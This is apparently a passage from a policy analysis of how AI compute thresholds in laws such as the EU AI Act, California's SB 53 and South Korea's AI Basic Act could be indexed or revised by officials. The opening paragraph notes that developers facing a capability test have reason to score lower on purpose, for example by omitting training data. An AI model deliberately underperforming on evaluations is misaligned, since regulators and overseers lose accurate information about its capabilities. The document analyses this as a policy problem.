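A legal test also reverses the usual incentive to score well. Developers normally want high scores because customers compare them, but a developer that would face new duties for matching the reference model has a reason to score lower, for example by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. This probably matters less for a company that sells its model on performance than for one that uses it internally.

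### What a slower rate would achieve

No other indexing formula tracks capability. Thresholds tied to the largest runs or to a sum of money rise in FLOP terms, so they exempt new models that can do everything the legislature was originally worried about. Epoch AI warns that soon after leading models become able to help novices develop biological weapons, many more people may be able to afford to train such a model. A falling threshold would cover those models. Their developers would also know this before training, in time to protect the model against theft, whereas a capability test can't give them that notice until there is a model to test.

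Supporters can add that a threshold is only a first filter, so setting it somewhat too low is a less serious error than setting it too high. This argument is convincing for small errors, but much weaker when the evaluation costs many times more than the model, or when the regulator receives so many notifications that it can't examine the important ones.

Heim and Koessler pointed out that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because society may adapt in the meantime. Erben and colleagues accept that these gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but would do so only as a last resort. They prefer other regulatory tools for capabilities that spread to smaller models, partly because a lower threshold could also cover many older models. They consider frontier-scale experiments on efficiency prohibitively expensive, and ask whether the enforcement authorities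 could fund a few targeted ones.

Such measurements might at least give the index an independent source. Google DeepMind, which develops very large models, paid for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and employs two of the paper's five authors. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a statutory index would need a publisher with no stake in the threshold.

A legislature could respond to the uncertainty by choosing a low rate. At twofold a year, the bottom of the Epoch essay's interval, the threshold would fall from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. The next table shows the effective compute of a model just below the threshold in the third year.

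| True yearly gain | With a fixed threshold (FLOP) | With a threshold that halves yearly (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the slow formula misses models with up to 125 times the effective compute of the original threshold, while a fixed threshold misses models with up to 1,000 times as much. If the true rate is 1.6-fold, the slow formula sets the threshold about half as high as it should be. The slow rate therefore corrects part of the error at little risk, and a model at the new threshold would still cost about $1 million to train. But the slow rate no longer holds capability constant, which was the reason for choosing this index.

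Capping the yearly change has almost the same effect. If the agency can cut the threshold by no more than half each year, the cap applies under every central estimate described here except Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold. The agency would still measure efficiency, but the measurements would rarely change the result.

Neither version handles sudden progress well. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that long periods of small refinements separate rare, large advances, so a smooth rate may be too fast for years and then far too slow. An agency could raise the rate when progress seems to speed up, but it might often do so by mistake. When Ho and colleagues (2025) tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

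A floor would rule out the absurd results. If the floor were 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would reach it after 25 months at a threefold yearly gain, 15 months at sixfold, ten months at 16-fold and seven months at 60-fold. After 25 months, all four estimates would give the same threshold. The estimate would affect only how soon the threshold reached the floor, and the legislature would have to choose the floor without a formula.

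## Revision by officials: the legal forms and the record so far

Even a formula based on algorithmic efficiency needs someone to choose the rate, the tests and the floor. A legislature can instead have officials use their judgment to keep the threshold current. No AI law now in force indexes its compute threshold, so any change has to come from officials or the legislature. Some officials have the power to write a new number into law, while others can only recommend one.

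### Who may change the number

Officials have the most freedom where the legislature leaves the threshold out of the statute. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties for AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by presidential decree, currently 10^26 FLOP. The government can change the threshold by decree without going back to the National Assembly.

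The 2023 US executive order, Executive Order 14110, also left the definition to the executive. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to update that definition "as needed on a regular basis." Until she acted, the default was 10^26 FLOP, but she could have chosen another number or measure. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26. Because the threshold rested on an executive order, a new president could remove it on his own. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it and before the Commerce Department had made the rule final.

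The EU AI Act sets the threshold in the statute, but the Commission can amend it. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary". This wording creates a duty but lets the Commission judge when it arises, so a court would probably find it hard to establish a breach. The same paragraph allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators to supplement compute. Under Article 97, either the European Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act, normally by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by three more.

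The European Commission has described this power in different ways. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, as it stood in March 2025, the Commission wrote that it "may update the threshold". In the *General FAQ* that accompanies its later guidelines, it wrote that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". Only the second wording reflects the duty in Article 51(3).

Neither wording includes a deadline, though other provisions of the AI Act do. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year. The amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also gave it until August 2, 2027 to adopt delegated acts limiting overlapping requirements for AI in certain regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. EU legislators evidently could have set a deadline for delegated acts in Article 51(3) as well, but they did not.

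The Commission set a different threshold through guidelines, which did not require a delegated act. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright, if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The Commission held a public consultation from April 22 to May 22, 2025, and published the guidelines before the duties applied on August 2. It can therefore settle a compute figure within a few months, at least when the figure is only indicative. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a provider can argue that its model is an exception.

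The same guidelines set a threshold that rises with model size, so it needs no revision as models grow. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

California's officials may only recommend. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the law's definitions still fit, and to report to the legislature. The statute also tells the department what to aim for. The definition of a frontier model should cover models at the frontier of AI development, and that of a large frontier developer should cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. The department must consider:

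- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them
- how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

SB 53's instructions are more detailed than Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, which mentions only technological developments and the state of the art, but they give officials much less power. SB 53 leaves changes to the compute threshold to the legislature, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency make them.

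The Department of Technology's first report is due by January 1, 2027, and none was public by early October 2026. If the legislature acted on the report during 2027, a new definition would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. Epoch AI's median projection is that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from about 30 to about 80 over that year, so a recommendation based on the models of 2026 would take effect after the number had more than doubled.

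According to Maldonado, the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, uses the same definition as California, New York and Illinois. Maldonado mentions a yearly reassessment only for California. If New York and Illinois have no such clause, they would keep 10^26 until their legislatures passed new laws, and a change in California would mean the three states no longer shared a definition.

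Maldonado would avoid this with a federal definition. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it regularly. The Center would consult the private sector. Officials would have a larger role than under SB 53 because they would write the definition as well as assess it.

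### Two years without an amendment in the EU

Only the EU's clause has had time to be tested. The US order did not last long enough, California's first report is not yet due, and South Korea's decree is less than a year old. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and in early September 2026 Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

In its answers of March 2025, the European Commission described the AI Office, its department for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, as "continuously monitoring technological and industrial developments". Any update would be meant to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". The Commission could change the number, add further thresholds, or do both. It reserved the matter for delegated acts or other official measures, rather than the code of practice that AI companies, researchers and civil society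 groups were then negotiating.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a July 30 article for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the Commission planned to update the threshold. It intended to inform member states of the plan on September 18, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where they are represented. France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and also wanted a mechanism that would let a provider rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

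The AI Act already has such a mechanism, so the experts were presumably asking for a simpler or broader one. According to the European Commission, a provider that notifies it of a model above the threshold can argue at the same time that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

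This procedure becomes more important as the threshold ages. A new model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP is now small compared with the largest ones, and its provider may easily show that it is less capable. But each case requires a notification, evidence and a decision, whereas a single delegated act could release all of these models at once.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre also assembled a group of 15 outside experts to provide technical advice, who worked from September 2024 to June 2025. In one of the resulting studies, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that the existing threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that a higher one would let the regulator concentrate on a manageable number.

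Epoch AI's estimates also lead to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. When the AI Act entered into force, the largest known training run, Gemini Ultra's, used five times as much compute as the threshold. Grok 4's used fifty times as much, so raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would restore the original ratio.

After the summer of 2025, there were fewer signs of a change to the compute threshold. In October, *EU Commission sets out focus of AI law amendments to improve implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described the revisions the Commission was considering for the Digital Omnibus. They concerned overlaps between laws, governance, support for innovation, exemptions for somewhat larger companies and a possible delay to the rules on high-risk systems. The threshold was not among the subjects Bertuzzi named. This was consistent with his July report that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold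 separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

The signals from early 2026 were mixed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had ranked the year's planned secondary legislation in an internal document and given low priority to the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk. However, the headline of LexisNexis' summary of the same document, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a "compute-threshold review" among the priorities. The top priority was an act on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including safeguards and fines.

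The low priority given to designation criteria also affects the threshold, because designation is how the Commission can reach a capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still designate models using factors listed in the Act, such as the number of users and access to tools. But without more detailed criteria, providers will find it harder to predict whether the Commission will designate their models.

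Two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. He described the issue as an early test of whether the Act can adapt to the market while remaining predictable.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) appears to have left the compute threshold unchanged. Its recitals describe the changes as targeted amendments that address certain difficulties in implementing the Act. Two Mondaq articles, one of them a summary of the main amendments, don't mention a new threshold. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk continued on their original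 schedule.

The Commission now has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel can alert the Commission to an individual model it considers as capable as the most advanced ones. It had made no known public recommendation on the threshold by early October 2026, and in any case only the Commission can propose a delegated act.

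### Possible reasons for the delay

The Commission reportedly wanted to keep the threshold out of the simplification reforms, which explains why the Omnibus did not change it. But the Commission could have adopted a delegated act without reopening the statute, and it has not publicly explained why it didn't. Several circumstances may have contributed.

Staffing is the most obvious problem. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian-language article drawing on Politico's reporting, said that the unit responsible for the most advanced models had trouble recruiting. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, including the months when the Commission was planning to brief member states. The head of the AI Office ran it until the unit got a new head in January 2026.

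The unit also had to prepare for enforcement. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information and access to models, order safety measures, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Omnibus added to the Office's work by making it solely responsible for certain AI systems built on general-purpose models and for those on very large online platforms.

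An office with few staff has reason to want a higher threshold, because fewer models would then need attention. But preparing the delegated act to raise it also takes staff time, so the office can end up with a threshold that creates more work than it can handle.

Disagreement about the aim of a revision may also have been an obstacle. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would restore its former distance from the largest known training run. But if the Commission wanted the threshold to track a constant level of capability, and algorithmic efficiency had improved threefold a year since August 2024, it would have to lower the threshold to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. France and Germany asked for an increase, and the Commission's stated purpose of singling out the most advanced models also supports one. However, an increase would exempt models more capable than any the legislators knew of when they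 chose 10^25.

Forecasts gave little guidance on how urgent the matter was. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. The unit could cope with the existing threshold for some time if there were 25 models, but could not cope at all with 2,007.

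Waiting also had fairly minor consequences until recently. Providers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. During that year, the AI Office relied on what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The notifications and dialogues probably gave it better data on training compute than outside researchers have. The record up to August 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly the Commission will act now that a provider just above the threshold risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

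The Commission may also have considered the question and decided to keep the threshold. Article 51(3) requires an amendment only when one is necessary, and does not require the Commission to publish a finding that none is. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a decision to keep the threshold from a failure to decide. A company planning its next model needs to know which happened, since a deliberate decision would be more likely to last.

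Two years without a change is short compared with other laws. The US Congress left its merger threshold at $15 million for 24 years. But the same delay leaves an AI threshold far more outdated, because the largest known training run grew tenfold in about two years, while the number of merger filings took eight years to triple. The EU's experience so far does not suggest that officials revise a threshold faster when its subject changes faster.

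It is harder to establish how much harm the delay has done. For models near the threshold, the delay has mostly widened coverage, which costs providers money and takes up regulators' time but leaves few large models unexamined. The risk to the public comes from efficient models that stay below 10^25 FLOP, and raising the threshold, as France and Germany wanted, would have left more of them uncovered. The EU's experience cannot show whether a faster revision would have been better.

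### Three procedures for keeping a threshold current

Erben and colleagues compared three ways to adjust the EU threshold. One is a formula, which they call a dynamic threshold. The other two rely on judgment, used either at set times or continuously.

| Procedure | How the threshold changes | Main advantage | Costs they concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic threshold | Automatically, with the scale of the largest training runs | Keeps up with growth in compute without a new decision | Uncertainty for developers, strategic disclosure, blindness to efficiency gains |
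| Regular review | By decision once or twice a year, after consulting industry and technical experts | Time to weigh technical advances, evidence of risk and the regulator's capacity | Developers can time their projects around the reviews; strategic disclosure; slow response to sudden advances |
| Ongoing assessment | By decision at any time, on the advice of a permanent expert body | Fast response and growing expertise | Large staff, need for safeguards, unexpected new duties for providers, strategic disclosure |

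They tentatively prefer ongoing assessment. A body that continuously tracks the relationship between compute and capability can notice trends that emerge between reviews, respond quickly to breakthroughs, and build more expertise than a committee that meets periodically. It also gives foreign regulators a permanent partner, which matters because developers might otherwise move to the jurisdiction with the loosest rules.

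Erben and colleagues note that they would probably have given different recommendations a year earlier, because models trained specifically to reason had appeared since then. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, a larger share than usual. A regulator that reviewed the threshold once a year could have noticed this change many months after it began.

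Erben and colleagues also describe two developments that would undermine a threshold based on compute. Developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones through post-training, which would raise capability while adding little compute. Or algorithmic efficiency might improve faster than training runs grow, which could require a lower threshold and a rule to keep old models out. They saw no sign of the first and considered the second more pressing. Noticing either early requires people who study new models as they appear.

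Ongoing assessment has considerable drawbacks. The body needs enough qualified staff and rules that keep it transparent and accountable. Providers may face an unexpected assessment of their models after the threshold changes. They may also try to influence the body by timing when they disclose capabilities, even for models they never release. Erben and colleagues think the faster response is probably worth the uncertainty, but they base this on general reasoning about the three procedures rather than a comparison of regulators that have tried them.

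The EU's experience casts some doubt on the preference. The AI Office is a permanent body that monitors developments continuously, so the EU has had something close to ongoing assessment for more than a year, but this has not changed the threshold. Erben and colleagues had a better-staffed body in mind, though. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models, and tportal counts 37.

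Whether 36 people are enough depends on how many models the unit must examine. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. If all 36 people did nothing but evaluate models, there would be about one person for every two models. With the 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues want a threshold to capture, there would be two to four people for each model. Erben and colleagues asked how many models the authorities could evaluate thoroughly, because they needed the answer to recommend a suitable threshold with confidence.

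The same study's summary recommends a firmer schedule, in which the enforcement authority would review the threshold twice a year with advice from technical experts. The authority would consider how many models the threshold captures, how much more capable recent models have become, and any evidence of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Permanent staff would follow developments between reviews and could call an extra one. This differs in emphasis from the preference for ongoing assessment, but the two are compatible because the staff would do the monitoring and the authority would have to make a decision at each scheduled review.

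At the growth rates Erben and colleagues use, training compute about doubles in six months, so a threshold that fits the leading models at one scheduled review will cover a wider group by the next. The researchers would have officials allow for this growth when setting the threshold. They also suggest publishing a projected range for future thresholds, based on growth of four- to fivefold a year. The range would not bind the regulator, but a developer whose training run takes two to six months could use it to plan. In practice, officials would then start from a growth formula and depart from it when they saw a reason to.

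They think the threshold will probably rise regularly, as long as compute keeps growing faster than efficiency. If evaluations repeatedly found little risk in the models just above the threshold, that would be a further reason to raise it. Evidence of serious risk would call for careful documentation, including monitoring after release. To limit surprises, the law could set a minimum time between changes, with an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs.

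The procedure for delegated acts would take up much of a twice-yearly cycle. After each review, the Commission would have to draft the act and then normally wait three months for possible objections from Parliament or the Council. If either institution extended the wait to six months, officials would begin the next review before the previous change had taken effect. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest training run would by then be more than twice the size of the one they had based their decision on. An emergency change under Article 51(3) would be subject to the same wait, unless both institutions announced early that they would not object.

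## Formula or judgment: the arguments premise by premise

A formula would spare the EU the months of waiting that follow each decision under Article 51(3). Its supporters also argue that it lets developers predict the threshold, resists lobbying and leaves the choice of values with the legislature. Supporters of official judgment reply that officials can weigh evidence a formula omits, respond to sudden changes, replace a measure that no longer works and be held accountable for their decisions. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have debated most of these claims for decades, usually about monetary policy, pensions or taxes. Their conclusions need some adapting because AI compute grows fivefold a year rather than a few percent.

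### Predictability for developers

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes them by timing. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, when a court or agency applies it. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to use, because each person has to work out what the law requires and each court has to do so again. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same question comes up often. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, since they can easily find out what it requires.

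By this definition, the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is a rule, and a duty for models that "match the most advanced ones" is a standard. But a number that officials revise is also a rule, as long as they announce it before a developer starts training. Kaplow's argument therefore supports having a number but has little bearing on who should change it. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex it is. A formula tied to estimates of algorithmic efficiency would be set in advance, but developers would still struggle to predict the next threshold. A fixed yearly rate is the easiest formula to plan around, but an official who publishes a schedule three years ahead offers much the same certainty.

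Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, make a stronger argument for binding officials in advance. They assume policymakers who know the effects of their actions and share society's aims. They show that even then, choosing the best action each time can give a worse result than following a rule, because people act on what they expect officials to do later.

Their simplest model has two periods. Officials choose policies π1 and π2, people make decisions x1 and x2, and S measures how well society does. People already take the expected π2 into account when they choose x1. An official who waits until the second period treats x1 as settled and chooses π2 so that

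∂S/∂x2 · ∂x2/∂π2 + ∂S/∂π2 = 0.

This counts the direct effect of the policy and its effect on second-period decisions. An official who could commit at the start would add a third term to the left-hand side, for the effect of the expected policy on first-period decisions:

∂x1/∂π2 · (∂S/∂x1 + ∂S/∂x2 · ∂x2/∂x1).

Discretion gives the best result only if this term is zero.

Their example is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build. If people believed the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams.

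A compute threshold could produce the same pattern. Suppose officials raise the threshold whenever many developers have crossed it without preparing for the duties. Each developer then has less reason to prepare, so officials repeatedly face a group of unprepared companies, and raising the threshold looks sensible each time. Under a formula that depends only on training compute, no developer gains by being unprepared. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is for AI, but a few large companies with legal departments are well placed to anticipate what a regulator will do.

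Kydland and Prescott's remedy suits AI compute thresholds less well than their diagnosis does. They want simple rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, and suggest that rule changes take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they would grow 25-fold during such a delay. Kydland and Prescott also advise steady policies, such as constant growth of the money supply, until economists have a tested theory of how the economy fluctuates. There is no tested theory of AI progress either, but holding a compute threshold steady is hardly neutral when AI is changing so quickly.

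### Whether officials act on time

The record of thresholds in other fields mostly supports those who expect delay. Congress left the merger threshold alone for 24 years. The Treasury required US banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 in 1972, and the threshold was the same half a century later. With inflation averaging 4% a year, an indexed threshold would have reached about $71,000 by then. Because the amount stayed fixed, banks had to report many transactions far smaller, in real terms, than those the Treasury had first chosen.

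Congress revised a second financial threshold sooner. In 2010 it required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. If the original amount had grown 4.5% a year, the average rate of the merger thresholds since 2005, it would have reached only about $71 billion by 2018. Congress went much further because it had changed its mind about which banks needed the strictest rules, and indexing the threshold to economic growth would not have reflected that change.

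Export controls on supercomputers are a closer parallel because they also concerned computing. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, US rules in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly but could not keep up. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were at best ineffective.

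Some of the delay comes from procedure. A US agency that wants to amend a regulation must normally publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them, issue a final rule and then wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. Reaching the final rule takes several months to several years. White House review typically adds several months for economically significant rules. If the whole process took 18 months and the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would be 11 times as large by the end.

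Legislatures can shorten the revision process by setting a deadline, limiting the comment period or letting an agency collect comments after a rule takes effect. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law gave a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". The EU went two years without an amendment under a clause that set no interval, which is stronger evidence against leaving the timing of official revision open than against official revision itself.

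Officials also act quickly when a change is popular. Before the United States indexed its Social Security pensions, Congress raised them by separate laws. Kelley and Humphreys, two former congressional staff members, show in a paper for a federal commission that the pensions generally rose faster than consumer prices. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a 10% increase and Congress passed 15%. In 1972 it added another 20%. Whether officials delay a revision or overdo it seems to depend a good deal on who benefits and how well organized they are.

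### Delay compared with a wrong formula

The harm from delay depends on how wrong the formula would have been. If the largest training run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, a threshold meant to stay at one tenth of that size should rise from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in three years. The table shows what the threshold would be under several fixed yearly rates of increase.

| Yearly change in the threshold | Threshold after three years (FLOP) | Distance from the target | Compared with the largest run |
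|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^25 | 125 times too low | 1/1,250 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^26 | 8 times too low | 1/80 |
| 5-fold | 1.25 × 10^27 | On target | 1/10 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^28 | 8 times too high | 4/5 |
| 50-fold | 1.25 × 10^30 | 1,000 times too high | 100 times as large |

If the correct threshold rises fivefold a year, an unchanged threshold is off by a factor of 125 after three years. A formula whose yearly rate is wrong by a factor of two is off by a factor of eight over the same period. If the rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the error reaches a factor of 1,000, which is worse than leaving the threshold unchanged. Measured by ratios, the formula is more accurate than an unchanged threshold as long as its yearly rate is between onefold and 25-fold.

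Officials who revise the threshold correctly but late can be put on the same scale. Their number is out by a factor of 5^d when d years have passed since it was right. Setting this equal to the formula's error after three years gives

d = 3 × ln(yearly error) ÷ ln 5.

For a yearly error of two, d is about 1.3 years, so officials who never let the threshold get more than 15 months out of date do better than this formula by the end of the third year. For a yearly error of ten, d is about 4.3 years, so even slow officials do better.

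Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of frontier training compute runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. If the true rate fell within that range, a formula set at fivefold would be off by at most a factor of about two after three years. To do as well, officials would have to keep the threshold less than about five months out of date, and neither the EU's procedure nor the American one allows that.

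The calculation assumes that growth continues. If the largest runs grew fivefold in the first year and then stopped, the target would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A formula that kept rising fivefold a year would set the threshold 25 times too high, above every model in existence, while the unchanged threshold would be five times too low. Forecasts of when growth will end have been unreliable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites 2018 research that expected the trend to end between 2022 and 2028, and a 2022 update that moved the range to 2030–2040.

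A peg to the largest completed run avoids this problem because it uses the run's actual size instead of an assumed rate. A wrong estimate of that size still shifts the threshold, but the error does not compound each year. If a legislature only wants to keep the threshold a set distance from the frontier, such a peg is better than a fixed rate. It is probably also better than waiting for officials to revise the threshold, given how slowly they have acted so far.

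But a threshold that is too high does more harm than one that is too low by the same ratio. A threshold eight times too low still covers all the leading models, along with many that don't need to be covered. One eight times too high is four fifths of the compute used in the largest training run, so it may cover only one developer. Since missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, a legislature that fixes a rate has reason to set it somewhat below its best estimate.

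Whether a formula or officials' judgment works better also depends on what the threshold is meant to do. If it is meant to hold capability constant, the formula needs a rate of efficiency gain, and published error bars for that rate run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Errors of a factor of ten a year are therefore quite possible, and officials who revise the threshold every few years can easily do better.

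### Lobbying and the politics of indexing

Legislators who index a benefit give up the chance to vote for popular increases before elections. In *Automatic Government*, Weaver (1988) argues that they do this because politicians often care more about avoiding blame for unpopular outcomes than about claiming credit. The book examines Social Security, food stamps, congressional pay, dairy price supports, the minimum wage and income tax brackets. By the late 1980s, programs with indexing provisions made up more than a third of the federal budget, and the effects of indexing varied considerably from program to program.

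This explanation fits an AI threshold fairly well. A legislator who votes to raise the threshold may be blamed if a newly exempted model causes harm, and one who votes to keep it may be blamed for burdening smaller companies. A formula protects the legislator from both kinds of blame. This makes a formula easier to adopt, but it isn't evidence that the formula will set the threshold at the right level.

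Governments can also weaken or drop a formula once it starts to cause losses. Weaver (2011), in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, studied pension formulas in Canada, Sweden and Germany that automatically adjust benefits or contributions when a system is under strain. Governments tend to weaken these formulas when the losses are large and an election is near. Germany adopted a formula in 1997 that tied pensions to life expectancy, and the next government withdrew it. The formulas last best where the parties that introduced them keep cooperating on pensions.

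A formula that raises the compute threshold eases the burden on developers, so they are unlikely to campaign against it. If a formula lowers the threshold, companies that were previously exempt become covered and have a strong reason to ask the legislature to suspend it. On Weaver's evidence, a formula that lowers the threshold would be much less secure, particularly if it brought in many companies at once.

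Even when interest groups leave the formula in place, they can argue about its inputs. Weaver distinguishes formulas that use projections from those that use recent data. Projections depend on assumptions, which politicians may be tempted to adjust to avoid an unpopular result. Politicians may also be accused of doing this when they haven't. Recent data leave less room for this but fluctuate more. An AI threshold that follows a projected trend would therefore be open to manipulation and accusations of it, while one that follows the latest record training run would be less stable.

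The choice of index can matter as much as the decision to index. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank that favors lower federal spending, argues that the price indexes behind US benefits have overstated inflation by 0.8% to 1.5% a year for more than 50 years, and puts the overpayment at $397.6 billion a year. Hemel (2020) describes how advocates in such disputes present the index or adjustment they favor as the more accurate one. An error of 0.8% to 1.5% a year compounds to a factor of between 1.5 and 2.1 over 50 years. A compute formula whose annual growth multiplier is wrong by a factor of two would be off by that factor after one year, so companies would have far more to gain or lose from its details.

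A formula gives companies fewer occasions to lobby over the threshold but makes each one matter more. Companies would have reason to pay lobbyists to influence every choice about how to count compute. The claim that formulas resist lobbying is still partly right, because a company just above the threshold may find it easier to persuade an official to make one exception than to persuade a legislature to rewrite a formula. The claim is most convincing for a simple formula whose inputs outsiders can check.

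### Who makes the value choice

Indexing keeps a policy the same "by some metric", in the words of *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same*, a chapter on indexing taxes and Social Security. It suits a policymaker who wants today's preferences to stay in force until someone changes them. Choosing the metric is a value judgment. A legislature that sets the threshold at one tenth of the largest training run has decided that rank matters more than absolute danger, while one that divides the threshold by efficiency gains has put absolute danger first.

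A formula forces the legislature to make this decision, which it could avoid by granting an agency discretion. US law puts little pressure on Congress to decide. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but courts have accepted guidance as loose as a requirement that rules be fair and equitable. They have struck down statutes for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the Supreme Court may become stricter, in which case a law that left the definition of a frontier model to an agency might need to include more guidance on what the definition should cover.

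Legislators can also state their values without a formula. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, SB 1047 would have had officials keep its thresholds aimed at models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. The bill set the goal but left officials to work out the numbers. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act gives much less direction.

Even a clear choice leaves open how long it should bind later legislatures. Shaviro (2015) summarizes two opposing views from a debate over the US federal budget. Steuerle objects that the "dead hand" of the past crowds out democratic choice, because programs that grow automatically leave later legislators little money to allocate. Kamin replies that adjusting policies in advance keeps them on their intended course and prevents artificial crises, and that later legislators can still change them.

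For compute thresholds, Kamin's reply seems stronger. A formula commits no public money, and a fixed number set in 2024 is just as much a past decision. But the objection has some force if the formula works so well that nobody reviews it. Legislators chose these thresholds when they knew little about the models they would cover, and they may want to reconsider the thresholds' aim as they learn more.

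### Evidence, sudden breaks and bad proxies

Some factors that affect risk are hard to put into any formula. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that methods applied after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Officials can also consider protective measures, which even a perfect index of effective compute would leave out.

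Critics usually reply that officials who are free to consider any factor may consider the wrong ones, such as the fortunes of a national company. Requiring officials to publish their reasons limits this risk but does not remove it. Officials also need to obtain evidence and have the staff to assess it, and the EU's unit for advanced models has been short of staff. The freedom to consider more evidence is a real advantage for an agency that tests models regularly, but only a slight one for an agency that relies mostly on published estimates.

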